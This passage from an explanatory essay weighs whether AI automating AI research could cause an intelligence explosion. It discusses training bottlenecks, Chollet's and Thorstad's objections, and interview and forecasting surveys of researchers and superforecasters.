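However efficient the second process becomes, the total never falls below the 50 units that the first one uses. The benefit of a further small improvement to the second process is proportional to its share of the total. At the start, making it 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After an eightfold improvement, another 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.11%. The AI system may be as inventive as ever, but its inventions hardly affect the next model, so they do little to speed up later research.

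A growth spurt can still be large if AI can reduce most of the cost of training. Suppose the second process accounts for 99 of the 100 units, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and research effort grows in proportion to overall efficiency. Efficiency could eventually rise 100-fold, but its growth begins to slow once the cost of the second process has fallen to 15 units, when overall efficiency has risen only about sixfold. Another spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the other process.

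Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making existing models cheaper to run or improving their performance. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. If general intelligence needs a new design, AI could produce several impressive jumps in efficiency and still leave the hardest part of the work to people.

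### Would gains on checkable tasks carry over?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research may resemble mathematics, a field in which models improved quickly. The comparison has some force because in both fields an AI system can attempt many problems, get a clear result and learn from it without waiting for a person. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one researcher at a leading laboratory said that models were already at about the 99.99th percentile in international mathematics and programming competitions in 2025.

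The resemblance is closest for small experiments. A computer can check a formal proof completely, but a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Even if Patel is right, his comparison mainly supports the claim that AI will become good at AI research. A system that excels at both subjects might not become good at negotiating a contract or running a school.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a narrow system built to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep updating a model while people use it. Such algorithms could help with almost any task. Residual connections offer some precedent, since language models took them from image recognition. This seems to be the best reason to expect narrow progress to become broad, because a learning method can work on tasks other than the ones it was discovered on.

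A search for better AI methods tends to find methods that score well on the benchmark it uses. If the benchmark allows unlimited practice, a method that learns from three examples may score no better than one that needs three million. Researchers, human or artificial, would have to test for efficient learning in unfamiliar settings, and the more unfamiliar the setting, the harder it is to build an automatic test that takes few resources to run.

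Research judgement is another obstacle. In 15 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily generate both. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

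More recent evidence on judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But agents running a similarly capable model still failed at the open-ended research projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. Choosing between two options at one point in a project is easier than noticing, after several days, that the whole project has gone wrong.

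Some fields also have to wait for physical experiments. The PhD student pointed out that proving a new drug works can take months or years of laboratory tests. A better AI system might choose more promising compounds and need fewer tests, but cells and patients would respond no faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to be uneven in this way, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

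A startup founder in the interviews went further and suggested that uneven abilities could stop self-improvement itself, because a system might get stuck wherever it lacks competence. This would apply only to abilities that AI research needs. Weak creative writing, one of the founder's examples, probably wouldn't delay the search for better algorithms.

### Chollet's objections

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" (quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, 2017). He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and argued that every known intelligence is specialised. In his example, an octopus's intelligence is suited to being an octopus, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive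 more than a few days.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and objected to drawing any useful conclusion about AI from it. Yudkowsky, who wrote the MIRI reply, explained the problem with an example about predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from earlier flips:

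chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of about 67%. It is more general than the fixed rule because it adapts to a coin with any bias. A person is more general still. If the coin repeated the pattern heads, tails, tails, a person would soon notice, whereas Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. None of the three can beat chance on a fair coin. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no patterns to learn, but the real world has many.

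This reply seems to refute Chollet's use of the theorem, since generality comes in degrees and nothing in mathematics prevents a machine from being more general than a person. But the reply doesn't show that a system gets more general by getting better at AI research, because a laboratory could keep perfecting the equivalent of the 73% rule.

Chollet also argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system, and that nobody can raise it indefinitely in a "brain in jar". Children who grow up without human culture, he wrote, don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that human brains evolved to rely on culture because it was always there, and that a designed system might not need it. Human Go players learn from teachers and a vast record of past games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo also started with records of past games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games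 against itself and within three days played far better than any person.

The Go example fits Patel's comparison with mathematics well but supports little beyond it. The rules of Go are the whole environment, so a computer can simulate any game perfectly and always determine who won. Nobody can simulate a drug trial or a classroom that well. A weaker version of Chollet's argument still holds for that kind of work, because better algorithms may reduce how much real experience a system needs but probably can't remove the need for it.

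Chollet says in an interview excerpt (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*) that recursive self-improvement is real but typically not explosive, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The two-process example shows how such a bottleneck could arise in training.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he disputes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average person's by several orders of magnitude.

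Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad warns against extending rapid growth so far, and cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Rejecting Bostrom's curve doesn't rule out the slower kinds of acceleration that Ord describes, though Thorstad's demand for evidence still applies.

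Thorstad's most relevant objection is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He accepts that AI would be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but argues that this growing difficulty "is a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would face it too.

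That seems right, and it is also an assumption of the Jones model. Thorstad notes that his claim is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. But growth in the AI workforce would compound over the same rounds.

His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger arguments against a thousandfold rise in intelligence than against human-level general intelligence. Chips can't shrink forever, and power plants take years to build. But human brains already achieve general intelligence within the laws of physics, so physical limits don't show that AI must stop short of it.

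Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Across chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

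This argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had. METR's time horizon is a later candidate, but its tasks lean towards programming, so the exponential trend is mostly evidence about narrow capabilities.

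Chalmers argued from Alan Turing's achievements that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad objects that many people in Turing's day were more intelligent than Turing but had far less talent for designing intelligent machines. If intelligence and design ability can vary separately in people, AI could also become much better at designing AI without a matching rise in general intelligence.

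The objections therefore succeed or fail for different reasons. Chollet's claim that all intelligence is specialised and Thorstad's distinction between intelligence and design ability both challenge the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. They would matter even if AI research kept accelerating and new algorithms never became harder to find. Thorstad's argument about computing power depends on intelligence being a single quantity with a scale on which to measure it. The arguments about fishing-out and bottlenecks concern diminishing returns and would apply even if one number captured intelligence perfectly.

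### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, with explosive growth in capabilities until the process no longer needs people. They then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" The definition assumes that capabilities rise as a whole, so we can't tell from the answers whether researchers expected a narrow acceleration or a broad one.

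Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Several interviewees at the companies attributed their confidence to seeing progress up close, though some also noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join. More sceptical interviewees thought the companies have reasons to exaggerate to investors.

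Field and colleagues didn't use a random sample, and they found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. The reasons participants gave are useful, but the proportions don't indicate what AI researchers in general believe.

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight experts with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

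This is a threefold acceleration in logarithmic terms. If effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, for example, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year. The question covers growth in effective compute from any cause, including larger training runs.

METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median forecast rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

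In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. The two groups disagreed even more about the chances of extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each of four such events, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and the medians still differed when participants assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. These medians come from only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so they aren't reliable estimates of the chances.

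Newer results have made parts of these forecasts out of date. Many participants expected AI to outperform people by 2027 on day-long research tasks in METR's RE-Bench, so such a result would hardly have changed their minds. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026 models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but still did badly at complex debugging. The threefold acceleration is still an open question. METR's later estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic can't be compared directly with the pilot's threshold because it covers one company and uses a faster, more recent period as its baseline.

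Experts in a larger panel expected a long gap between narrow and general ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037. If Naam's calculation from the public capabilities index is right, GPT-6 Astra passed that mark in September 2026. But even assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date for it was 2050, two decades after their date for the software tasks.
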